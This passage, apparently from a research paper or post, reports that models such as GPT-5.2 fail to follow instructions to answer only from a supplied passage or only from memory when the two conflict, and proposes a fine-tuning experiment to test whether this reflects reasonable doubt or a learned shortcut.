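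Sun and colleagues found a similar failure in a more recent model. When told to use only the passage, GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower if the passage made an implausible claim that contradicted its memory than if the passage agreed with its memory. When told to use only its memory, its score fell from 89% to 34% if the passage contained a plausible contradiction. Uncertainty about which source to use can't explain these errors, because each instruction specified the source.

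One experiment could separate the two explanations more directly. Researchers could fine-tune two copies of a pretrained model on equal numbers of true passages, giving one copy passages it needs and the other passages it does not need. They would then give both copies the same contradictory passages, from sources with good or bad records, and ask what each passage states and what is actually true. Some passages should be correct updates to facts that have changed since pretraining, and others should describe invented people, to check that both copies can still take information from a passage.

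If answering from memory reflects reasonable doubt about the passage, both copies should accurately report what every passage states, and should prefer memory on the second question only when the source has a bad record. If it is a shortcut learned from redundant passages, the second copy should answer from memory more often than the first, even when the source is reliable and the question is only about what the passage states.
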